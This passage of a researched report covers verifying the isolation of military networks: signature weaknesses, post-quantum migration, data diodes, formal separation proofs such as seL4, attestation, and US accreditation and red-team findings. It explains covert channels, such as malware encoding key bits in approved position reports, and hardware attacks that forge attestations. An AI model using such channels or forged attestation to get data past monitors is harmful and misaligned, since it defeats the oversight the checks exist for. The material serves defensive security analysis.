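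Experts read the list differently. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA already required 384-bit curves or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits and would have listed the same exceptions without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't imply that it is weak.

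Hurst is right that the wording alone cannot settle the matter. But Soghoian (2026) relays Bruce Schneier's claim in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a reliable source had described P-256, one of the most common of these curves, as broken. The claim is second-hand, its source is anonymous, and cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is merely faster than it should be. Still, it makes Valsorda's reading somewhat more likely, and a site would be prudent to plan as if that reading were correct.

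In the worst case, an attacker could calculate a supplier's private key from its public key, which anyone can look up, and then sign any file in the supplier's name. The signature would pass the technician's check at download and every later check by a machine. Isolation would still help, because the attacker would need to get the file into the download or onto the disc, but signature checking, one of the main defences along the route, would no longer stop it. National security systems may not rely on the listed algorithms themselves, but they run commercial products whose makers may use those algorithms to sign updates.

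A site can rely less on the supplier's signature by getting the file's hash through a separate channel, such as a letter or a phone call to a known engineer, and comparing it with the hash of the download. None of the algorithms the NSA gave as examples is a hash function.

### Post-quantum signing

The long-term remedy is to switch to post-quantum signatures, which rely on different mathematics. Cryptographers developed them because a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves, but Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new US standards also avoid the weaknesses the two companies found. The main US standard for post-quantum signatures, ML-DSA, is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. At the strength the NSA requires, an ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The larger size hardly matters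 for a large update but can be awkward for a small chip that checks firmware as a machine starts.

There is some doubt about ML-DSA's long-term security. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate result on lattices a few days before the joint statement. Anthropic said the result posed no practical threat but left it "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. For software and firmware, the NSA also allows two older methods, LMS and XMSS, which depend only on hash functions. They are a more conservative choice but require careful record-keeping, because each signature uses up a one-time key and signing two files with the same key could allow a forgery. A company that restored its signing machine from an old backup might reuse keys without realising it.

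New equipment for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, Otto reports. A June 2026 order gave other important federal systems until the end of 2031 to adopt quantum-resistant signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Soghoian notes that NIST, the US standards agency, has promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their systems by mid-2027.

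The switch itself is risky because machines usually accept a new verification key only in a file signed with the old one. Anyone who could forge old signatures could therefore supply a false key before the real one arrives. An air-gapped site can avoid this by having one trusted courier bring in the new key and another bring in its hash.

Some machines cannot switch to post-quantum cryptography because the manufacturer permanently built the algorithm that checks their firmware into a chip. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that owners may have to replace such hardware. Owners who do so would have to check the new machines for tampering from the beginning.

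## Can separation between networks be proved?

No buyer can inspect every chip or read every update, so some engineers aim for a separation that would hold even if the software on one side were hostile. A data diode does this with hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. Another approach is to use verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that can rule out every leak of a stated kind, including those that testers didn't try.

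### Data diodes and cross-domain solutions

In a typical data diode, a light source on the sending side shines down an optical fibre to a sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so no software fault can reverse the flow. An inspector can check the device largely by looking at which way it points and whether any other cable, such as a shared management link, bypasses it. The main drawback is that the receiver cannot report a damaged file, so senders often transmit everything more than once.

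A diode that lets data only into a secret network stops leaks through that link but still admits hostile files, as with the satellite photographs. It would have blocked the descriptions of isolated machines that GoldenJackal's operators relied on, but it would not have stopped Stuxnet, which did not depend on data coming back out.

Many military networks need traffic in both directions. A headquarters on a secret network might send aircraft positions to an ally's less secret network and receive documents in return. Armed forces handle this traffic with a cross-domain solution, a gateway that filters data passing between networks of different classification. The gateway might check that every number in an outgoing message is in the permitted range, and convert each incoming document to an image to remove any hidden program.

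Filters work best on rigid formats. A position report with six numbers leaves far less room for unexpected content than a 40-page document. The filter is also a program that reads hostile files, so a flaw in it could give an attacker control of the one machine connected to both networks.

### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to be able to share a computer. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, wrote rules to keep secrets from reaching people not cleared to see them. A program may not read data above its own security level or write data to a lower one. The second rule stops a hostile program run by someone with a high clearance from copying secrets into an unclassified file.

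Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity. Biba's levels rank data by how trustworthy they are. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

Suppose a planning system ranks above the public internet in both secrecy and trustworthiness.

| Action | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| The planning system reads a public weather forecast | Allowed | Forbidden |
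| The planning system posts to a public website | Forbidden | Allowed |

If the computer enforces both sets of rules, no data can pass in either direction. Any useful connection therefore needs an exception, where a person or program decides that a particular forecast is safe to import or a particular report is safe to release. A cross-domain solution makes thousands of these decisions a day, and neither set of rules can be used to check whether it makes them well.

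### Noninterference

A system can also leak without anyone reading or writing a forbidden file. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a broader test in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Suppose that High and Low share a computer, and Low must learn nothing about what High does. Take any sequence of commands, w, from the two of them. The system has the property of noninterference if

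what Low sees after w = what Low sees after w with High's commands removed

for every possible w.

Now suppose both users save files in a shared folder, although neither can open the other's files. High creates a file called "plan". When Low tries to create a file with the same name, the attempt fails because the name is taken. Without High's command, Low's attempt would have succeeded. The system therefore fails the test, even though Low never opened High's file. Hostile software running as High could send Low a message this way, creating a file for each 1 and none for each 0. Giving the users separate folders would fix the leak, because Low would then get the same result whether or not High had created a file.

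Nobody can test every sequence of commands, because there are infinitely many. A proof can instead cover one command at a time. It has to show that High's commands never change anything Low can see, and that if two situations look the same to Low, they still look the same after any command from Low. If both hold for every kind of command, they hold for sequences of any length.

Strict noninterference would forbid a gateway from releasing anything. A variant called intransitive noninterference lets information flow between two areas only through approved intermediaries. *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification*, a 2013 presentation from the Australian research institute NICTA, uses an example with the internet, a malware filter, an audit area and a work area. A proof of this kind can show that no path bypasses the filter, but not that the filter recognises malware.

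### The confinement problem

The shared folder is an example of a covert channel. Butler Lampson drew attention to such channels in 1973 when he described the confinement problem, which is how a customer can let someone else's program process private data without it passing the data to the program's owner. Even with its access to files and networks blocked, the program could hide information in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the processor so that an accomplice on the same machine can measure the slowdown.

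The Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, accepted that some covert channels would remain. The Orange Book classed rates above 100 bits a second as high, because many terminals then ran at about that speed. It considered rates below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings, but recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

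These thresholds protect documents better than encryption keys, which are short enough to leak within minutes even at 1 bit a second. A covert channel can also hide in messages that a gateway correctly approves. Suppose a secret system sends an ally an aircraft's position every ten seconds, and malware controls the last digit of the latitude and longitude. The two digits have 100 combinations, so each message can carry about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). A 256-bit key would leak in 39 messages, or six and a half minutes, and the Orange Book would have tolerated that rate. The gateway could round off those digits, but the ally would then get less precise positions, and the malware could start altering the next digit.

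### The seL4 proofs

The most thorough attempt to prove separation in software is the verification of seL4, a microkernel first developed at NICTA. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A microkernel does little else, which keeps it small enough to verify.

A program on seL4 can use an area of memory or a message channel only if it holds a token for it, called a capability. Researchers first proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification says. They then proved that no program can ever gain more authority than the system's policy gives it, or change data without permission, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In their 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved intransitive noninterference for all 8,830 lines of the C code, which means that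 in a suitably configured system, no program can learn anything about another except through channels that the policy allows. This rules out leaks like the shared folder, in which one program alters something the kernel stores and another detects the change.

On some processors, another tool checks that the machine code matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. For this one program, that check is a better defence against Thompson's attack than comparing two compilers. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design used in most phones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

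The seL4 developers publish a list of the assumptions the proofs rely on. The table shows how the main ones, and another about configuration, could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The processor works as the model describes | The chip has a design flaw, or someone has tampered with it |
| Devices that access memory directly do so safely | A faulty or hostile network card overwrites another program's data |
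| The assembly code and start-up code are correct | A bug sits in one of the few parts without a proof |
| The configuration meets the proof's conditions | An engineer gives a program one capability too many |

The assumption about devices is especially hard to meet on AI servers, because accelerators and network cards constantly move data to and from memory without going through the kernel. Separate hardware can limit which memory each device reaches, but only if it is configured correctly. Servers also have dozens of processor cores, but Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multicore version of seL4 as work in progress.

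Configuration is hard to get right. Klein and colleagues estimate that the control software of a small drone involves tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so they use a tool that generates the settings and proves that they match the engineers' plan. Until June 2026, developers who wanted the information-flow guarantee also had to set each program's share of processor time in advance and keep it fixed while the system ran. Proofcraft has since verified a more flexible scheme that allows, for example, longer turns while the machine starts up.

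The proof does not cover timing channels, because its model has no clock. Suppose High and Low take turns on a processor with a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If High fills the cache during its turn, it displaces Low's data, which Low then takes slightly longer to read. Low can measure the delay and learn something about what High did. In the model, this run looks the same to Low as one in which High leaves the cache alone, because Low reads the same values in both. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that, for reasons like this, information-flow proofs "can never be absolute". Trustworthy Systems has tested ways for the kernel to close timing channels and is trying to prove that they succeed.

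### Attacks on an unmanned helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested seL4 against human attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team (attackers hired by DARPA) gained enough control of the original version to crash it or send it anywhere. Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016) identifies the team as staff of the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, who attacked the programme's smaller quadcopter at the end of each 18-month phase.

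Boeing's engineers did most of the redesign. They put the mission computer's existing software inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4, split it into parts and rewrote the critical ones. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the finished system had two partitions. One contained the security-critical code, which communicated with the ground station and the flight-control computer. The other ran the camera software on an ordinary copy of Linux.

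In the final trial, in February 2017, the red team had all the code and documentation and started with full control of the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack on it had succeeded. They also attacked with a virus on a USB stick. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the helicopter had a USB port for saving flight data, although American military systems usually restrict such ports. The attacks compromised some subsystems in flight but did not affect safe flying. DARPA was confident enough to run the test with two pilots on board.

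The trial is good evidence because the attackers began inside the system, while most real attackers would first have to break in. But it mainly tested whether they could take over the aircraft, so it is weaker evidence about whether a patient spy could get secrets out through a timing channel. The camera also still could not be trusted. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send false data through the approved channel, so the mission software had to check what it received. The proofs covered the kernel and some other components, but the argument that these made the whole aircraft secure was informal.

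DARPA has continued this work in a newer programme called PROVERS. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 into mission software for air vehicles.

### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to using proofs more widely has been the labour they require. The original verification of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for every line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would make proofs much cheaper. A language model's mistakes do little harm because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, and the model can try again. For the same reason, a defence ministry does not have to trust the model or the company that made it.

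This has largely come true. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. Projects were already testing these libraries by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random files to see if it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times as many as for seL4. But line count is a poor measure of a proof's value, and "does not crash" is a much simpler property than noninterference.

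The result still matters for isolated networks, because many hostile files work by exploiting memory errors in the software that opens them. One of the bugs Claude found was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A gateway built from verified file readers would be much harder to break into. The proofs would not stop a program that was deliberately written to do harm, because software that never crashes can still send every document to an enemy.

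According to OpenNET, the proofs do not cover programs that run several threads at once, code that loads while the program is running, or misbehaving hardware. They also model a RISC-V processor, whereas most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, so this gap may soon close.

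A proof checker cannot determine whether a specification describes what people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that mistakes in the specification become the bigger worry as proofs get easier to produce. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a collection of programming problems that researchers use to test AI verification, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of 161 entries. People would presumably take more care over a military gateway, but there may be a lot to check. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code.

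The software that a verified program runs on can also contain errors. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified file-compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof was sound, but it did not cover the runtime.

### Measured boot and attestation

A proof about a program is useful only if the machine is running that program. Measured boot lets someone check this remotely, usually with a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

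1. When the machine starts, a small piece of permanent code computes a hash of the firmware and sends it to the TPM before running the firmware.
2. The TPM combines this hash with the value it already holds and stores the hash of the two together. Software can add to this record but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a hostile program that loads later cannot erase the evidence.
3. The firmware does the same for the next program before starting it, and so on up to the operating system.
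4. A checker elsewhere sends a random number. The TPM signs the number and the stored value with a private key that is meant never to leave the chip. This signed report is the attestation.
5. The checker compares the value with one calculated from the approved files. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.

An attestation is good evidence of which files the machine loaded, but not of what has happened since. If an attacker takes over a program an hour after it starts, the stored value stays the same. The tampered SolarWinds update would also have passed attestation, because it was the file that customers had approved.

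Some processors go further and run a program in a protected area that even the operating system cannot read or alter. They encrypt the program's data whenever it is in main memory. *Crossroads* (2026) explains that such a processor can sign an attestation that ties an output to the program that produced it, so an outsider does not have to trust the rest of the machine.

In 2025 researchers published several attacks on this kind of protection, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require someone to open the server and place a small device between a memory module and its slot (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). They work because the processors encrypt identical data at the same address the same way each time, which can reveal secrets without breaking the cipher. The TEE.fail team extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could falsely attest that software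 was running in a protected area. Preventing the attacks would require new memory-encryption hardware, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic to wait for. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

These attacks do little to help a remote hacker. They matter most when the person who wants the attestation does not control the building, because whoever does could install the device and forge the report. A military that guards its own servers can still use attestation to detect altered software if it also controls who opens the machines and checks for tampering before delivery.

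Another technique does not rely on the processor's secrets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a given answer, but such a proof would not show whether the server had also sent a copy elsewhere.

### From the model to the installed machine

A separation proof rules out the leaks it covers, provided that the program file, the configuration and the processor all match the model. An engineer can compare hashes to confirm the file is the right one and check the configuration against the policy, but nobody can check the processor as completely. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs use side effects of the way processors run instructions ahead of time to infer data they had no permission to read. The affected chips mostly followed their published manuals,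 which did not describe those side effects. A proof based on such a manual would still have been valid, but it would not have covered the leak.

The proof also applies only to the machine it describes. A verified gateway cannot prevent someone from running a second cable between the same two networks or carrying data across on a USB drive, and it does not stop radio emissions from a screen.

Proof is therefore most useful for a small gateway that carries all the traffic between two networks. It can have few components, a fixed configuration and software that rarely changes, so a team could check most of the proof's assumptions on site and repeat the check after each update. An AI server has many more components, most of which have no proof, and its software changes often. For now, putting verified gateways and diodes around the server is probably more practical than proving that the server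 itself keeps data apart.

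## How do defence authorities check isolation, and what have they found?

A proof about one gateway does not cover who can enter the server room, what else someone has plugged in or who maintains the machines. In the United States, a senior officer or civilian called an authorising official considers these matters for each military system and decides whether to grant an authorisation to operate.

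### From control list to signature

Suppose a squadron wants to run new planning software on a Secret network. Its staff first rate how much harm a leak, a false entry or an outage would do. The rating determines which security requirements, called controls, they should start with from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military systems end up with several hundred, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for a Georgetown University research centre. One control might require encrypting data sent between buildings, and another might limit who may bring in a USB drive. The squadron's contractor puts the controls in place and collects evidence, such as scan results and written procedures.

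An assessor compares this evidence with the system and reports what is missing. The authorising official reads the report and a list of weaknesses the squadron promises to fix later, then approves the system if the remaining risk seems acceptable. A contractor may do the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. The approval lasts up to three years. The system needs separate permission from DISA to join SIPRNet, and DISA asks for a diagram of the system's connections.

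Software built for a platform that officials have already approved may inherit more than 80% of its controls, and the evidence for them, from that platform. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but a mistake in the platform's assessment then affects every program that runs on it.

Carroll found that assessments range from a verbal approval over the phone to a physical audit. An authorising official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. An official with 300 systems and three-year approvals would have to make about 100 decisions a year, or one every two and a half working days. Under this pressure, a file that looks complete and familiar tends to pass more easily, regardless of how secure the system is. Some programmes also look for an official who asks for less. A signature therefore shows that someone accepted the risks listed in the file, but the file may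 not list all of the system's risks.

### Rooms, cables and unknown connections

Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence need their own approval. Inspectors check the locks and alarms, and every pipe, duct and cable that passes through the walls. A cable carrying unencrypted secret data outside a protected area runs through a sealed or alarmed conduit, which staff check for damage. Some sites also need tests for electromagnetic emissions.

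Specialist teams search for hidden devices by checking for radio transmissions and using a non-linear junction detector. The detector sends out a radio signal and picks up the distorted echo that semiconductors return, so it can find a bug inside a wall or a wooden desk even when the bug is switched off. It is nearly useless on a computer, because the computer's own semiconductors also return an echo.

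Inspectors look for unknown network connections by tracing cables by hand, scanning for wireless signals, and comparing the devices that respond on the network with the inventory. The comparison requires a good inventory, which US Strategic Command lacked during the agent.btz clean-up in 2008. A mobile modem that is switched off during the inspection could escape both electronic searches, so inspectors still need to trace cables, even though it is slow.

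### Britain and NATO

Britain's defence ministry used to have specialist accreditors who approved systems much as American authorising officials do. In 2023 it began replacing accreditation with a policy called Secure by Design, under which the people who run a project remain responsible for its security throughout its life. They can't stop managing security once a system has a certificate, but they also have to judge risks while under pressure to deliver. The US military deliberately separates running a project from judging its security risks, so that cost and schedule don't override security.

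NATO has kept formal accreditation. Member states accredit their own systems that handle NATO secrets, and NATO bodies accredit the alliance's own systems. Connecting two separately managed systems normally requires an agreed statement of the security requirements for that link. This helps inspectors check isolation, because a cable with no matching statement is a sign that something is wrong.

### Four kinds of evidence

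Authorities in all these systems draw on four kinds of evidence. They review documents such as diagrams, contracts and logs. They run configuration scans, in which software compares the settings of known machines with an approved list. They search for undeclared connections. They also use red teams, which attack the computer system within agreed rules.

| Claim | Documents | Configuration scan | Search for unknown connections | Red team |
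|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No outside network path | List the intended links | Finds extra network cards and active radios on known machines | Tests the claim directly | Can prove that a path exists |
| 2. Controlled removable media | Give the rules and records | Can reveal which drives staff have used | May turn up stray drives | Can test whether staff plug in a strange drive |
| 3. No usable emissions | Record past emission tests | No help | Finds transmitters, but not faint emissions | Rarely any help |
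| 4. Untampered hardware | Record who handled it | Can check some firmware | May find an added radio | Little help |
| 5. Clean software and data | Record sources and signatures | Finds known malware and missing fixes | May pick up malware's signals | Shows how far hostile code could spread |
| 6. No supplier access | Record what the supplier declared | Finds accounts and remote-access programs | Can find a maintenance line | Can try the supplier's route, if the rules allow |

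Documents are relevant to every claim, but they are usually the weakest evidence because they describe what people intended or reported. Scans can catch people breaking the rules. Windows records which USB drives have been connected to a computer, so comparing that record with the list of officially issued drives might have exposed the unofficial ones in Japan's army months earlier.

If a red team fails to get in, the value of that result depends on how skilled the team was, how long it had and which routes were off limits. No method in the table checks emissions or hardware well. Those need specialised tests, which few systems receive.

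### Red teams and American weapons

The best-known findings come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reviewed tests that the Pentagon's own teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development, and interviewed the officials in charge, but ran no tests itself.

The testers had found that nearly all the weapons had weaknesses that could endanger a mission. In one case, two people took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment.

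Programme officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic, IEEE-USA InSight reported. A presentation on the review, *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), listed "pointing to controls" among the cultural problems. The officials were using documents to answer evidence from an attack, which is poor reasoning when a tester has already got past the controls. They may sometimes have been right, though, that a real enemy could not start from the same position as the tester.

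One weapon in the review kept out remote users but not insiders, according to Lygaas. An isolated system could easily have the same weakness, because its owners may see little need for internal defences.

These results don't give a failure rate for classified networks. The sample was not random, the weapons were still in development, and engineers may have fixed many of the flaws since. But the tests were limited, and GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total.

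### Findings since 2018

Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture* that red teams found Pentagon networks harder to break into in fiscal 2018, but the Pentagon's test director judged that adversaries were improving at least as fast. The assessment drew on 50 tests with military commands and nearly 70 other events, according to MeriTalk. The director acknowledged that red teams were less capable than the most advanced real attackers, so a network that resisted one of these teams might still have fallen to a foreign intelligence service.

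The same year, the Pentagon's inspector general visited five sites that held technical information about missile defences. Some had left server racks unlocked or failed to encrypt data on removable drives, and one unfixed software flaw had been public since 1990.

Later reviews found problems in planning and contracts. In 2021 GAO reported that three of five weapon programmes had signed contracts without cybersecurity requirements. Some contracts only required the company to comply with the risk framework, and contractors said this requirement was too vague to act on. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that two of 24 business computing programmes had no cybersecurity strategy and four had no plan for zero trust, an approach that checks every user and device even inside the network. Business systems are mostly less sensitive than classified ones, so the findings about them are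 only indirect evidence about isolation.

In December 2025 the inspector general reported on messages that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent from a personal phone over Signal, a commercial app. The messages gave strike times a few hours before American aircraft attacked targets in Yemen, and some details matched information that the military command had marked Secret. The secretary has the power to declassify such information, but the case still illustrates a limit of network scans, which will not detect a person reading something on a secret network and typing it into a phone.

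DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the test director's latest, also shows gaps in the testing. DOT&E had too little data to evaluate whether Cyber Command's main set of systems for cyber operations could withstand an attack. It had recommended changes in each of the two previous years. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the test office to 46 staff, about half its previous size, which will probably make these gaps harder to close.

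### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. These systems, at impact levels 4 and 5, held sensitive but unclassified data, some of which directly supported military operations. DISA said the practice took place in "select unclassified environments". There is no public evidence that it extended to SIPRNet or any other classified network.

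The Pentagon requires people with access to such data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft's workforce is global, and hiring enough Americans would have been expensive, so the company used "digital escorts", who were Americans with security clearances. When something needed fixing, an engineer in China filed a request and met an escort on a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the government's cloud.

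The arrangement depended on the escorts recognising a harmful command, and many could not. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job at $18 an hour and listed technical skills as desirable but not essential. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with staff in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He added that the escorted engineers could have disrupted only a limited range of systems.

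Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts were trained, and that other safeguards included automated code checks and an internal review of requests. The claim about direct access was accurate, but malicious code does the same damage if an escort pastes it in. The logs and reviews were a better defence, though Microsoft would not give details about the reviews. Nobody has shown that an engineer misused the arrangement.

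Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts. Its 125-page security plan of February 2025 did explain, in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through, that screened operators would escort unscreened personnel. But according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy, the plan did not mention that some of the unscreened people were foreigners working in China. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

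An outside assessor, Kratos, had also examined Microsoft's cloud. The government calls such assessors independent, but the company being assessed chooses and pays them. A former Microsoft employee said Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos vehemently denied. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that some of the engineers were abroad.

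Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had already complained to a Pentagon hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three other people, then closed the case that August and referred it to DISA's management. When reporters asked a year later, a DISA spokesperson initially could not find anyone who had heard of digital escorts.

Most technical checks would miss a connection made through remote maintenance like this. A scan would have found an American with a valid account, and a search for unknown links would have found only the escort's approved session. If an escort had read commands from one screen and typed them into a separate machine, the arrangement would even have met the definition of an air gap, because the data would have crossed only by a deliberate human act. An assessor could have discovered the problem by watching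 an escort work for an afternoon and asking who was on the call.

The policy changed quickly after the story was published. ProPublica reported that Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", and Microsoft said it had stopped using staff in China for this work. In August Hegseth announced an investigation and a third-party audit. According to ProPublica, new rules in September barred personnel from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Suppliers must also log each command, along with the escort's identity and the engineer's country of origin. The rules still allow engineers from other foreign countries, so they are looser than Hegseth's statement.

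Congress put the ban into law in December 2025, but published summaries differ on whom it covers. ProPublica says it covers people based in China and other adversarial countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) refers instead to citizens of those countries, and says the ban applies even under American supervision. The difference would matter for a Chinese citizen working in Seattle or an American working in Shanghai. The law also requires annual briefings to Congress, the first by June 2026. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 how the investigation and audit were going.

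The logging rule is probably the most useful of these changes, because an inspector can compare the logs with what happened on the machines. A nationality rule doesn't stop an intelligence service from recruiting someone of the required nationality.

### Continuous monitoring

An approval can go out of date within weeks. If assessments are three years apart and someone adds an unauthorised cable at a random time between them, the cable will stay in place for 18 months on average, even if the next assessment is certain to find it. A monthly check that could detect the cable would cut the average to about two weeks.

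Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll found that programmes rarely achieve it. Many never built the automation it needs, and the few staff available for it also have to handle new approvals. Officials also disagree about which changes are significant enough to need a new review, so programme staff may install an update without one and hope that nobody objects.

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the old process, which the department described as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" in a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025). The new version has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations). A chart in DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches them with the old steps in the same order, so most of the change would have to come from automation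 and live monitoring. The Software Fast Track, a separate plan from the same year, is meant to speed up approval by using automated tools to review suppliers' bills of materials and other security evidence.

The overhaul was still under way in mid-2026. Aaron Bishop, the Pentagon's chief information security officer, said of the existing process, "I hate it the way it is today," and promised reforms over the coming months, according to GovConWire's *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says* (2026). He wanted live data from working systems to replace paperwork that could be wrong within six months. In August, Carroll wrote that it was too early to judge the new framework's effects.

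Isolated systems are difficult to monitor live. Sending monitoring data to a central office creates a new outward connection, and malware could hide stolen information in that data even if it passes through a data diode. Local staff could monitor an air-gapped system instead, but many sites would struggle to find people with the skills.

### The case for and against speed

Slow approval causes harm. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that fixes for known operational problems had sat awaiting approval, and believed the software involved had contributed to civilian deaths. One security firm's survey of 20 projects found that approval took as long as 36 months for some. An Amazon Web Services employee said long approvals delay better security designs in the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Authorising officials have little reason to hurry, because a breach is more likely than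 a delay to damage their careers. Congress tried to correct this in the law for fiscal 2026, which sets deadlines for approvals and requires officials to explain in writing when they miss them.

Faster approval also leaves less time to notice arrangements like the digital escorts. Carroll wants quicker decisions but opposes skipping the initial assessment, because no financial penalty can undo a leak of sensitive data. Carroll would instead publish a short list of critical controls and have AI red teams continually attack each system after approval.

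Much of the promised speed comes from reciprocity, in which one official accepts another's assessment. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants to make it a foundation of the new process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. Reciprocity makes good sense for software flaws, which are the same wherever the software runs, but much less for network paths, removable drives and emissions, which depend on the building and the people in it. The Pentagon could save a lot of time by accepting software assessments automatically, and could then use some of the freed staff to inspect sites.

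Checks on contractors' own networks have also become lighter, at least for now. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the department halted a plan to require outside certification and kept self-assessments during the review. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Katie Arrington (2026) argued for improving the contractor standard rather than loosening it. As acting chief information officer in 2025, she had talked of "blowing up" the approval process for military systems. The two positions are compatible, since a process can be too slow even if its checks are worthwhile. Assessment by an outsider whom the contractor pays is imperfect, as the Kratos case suggests, but it is probably better than self-assessment.

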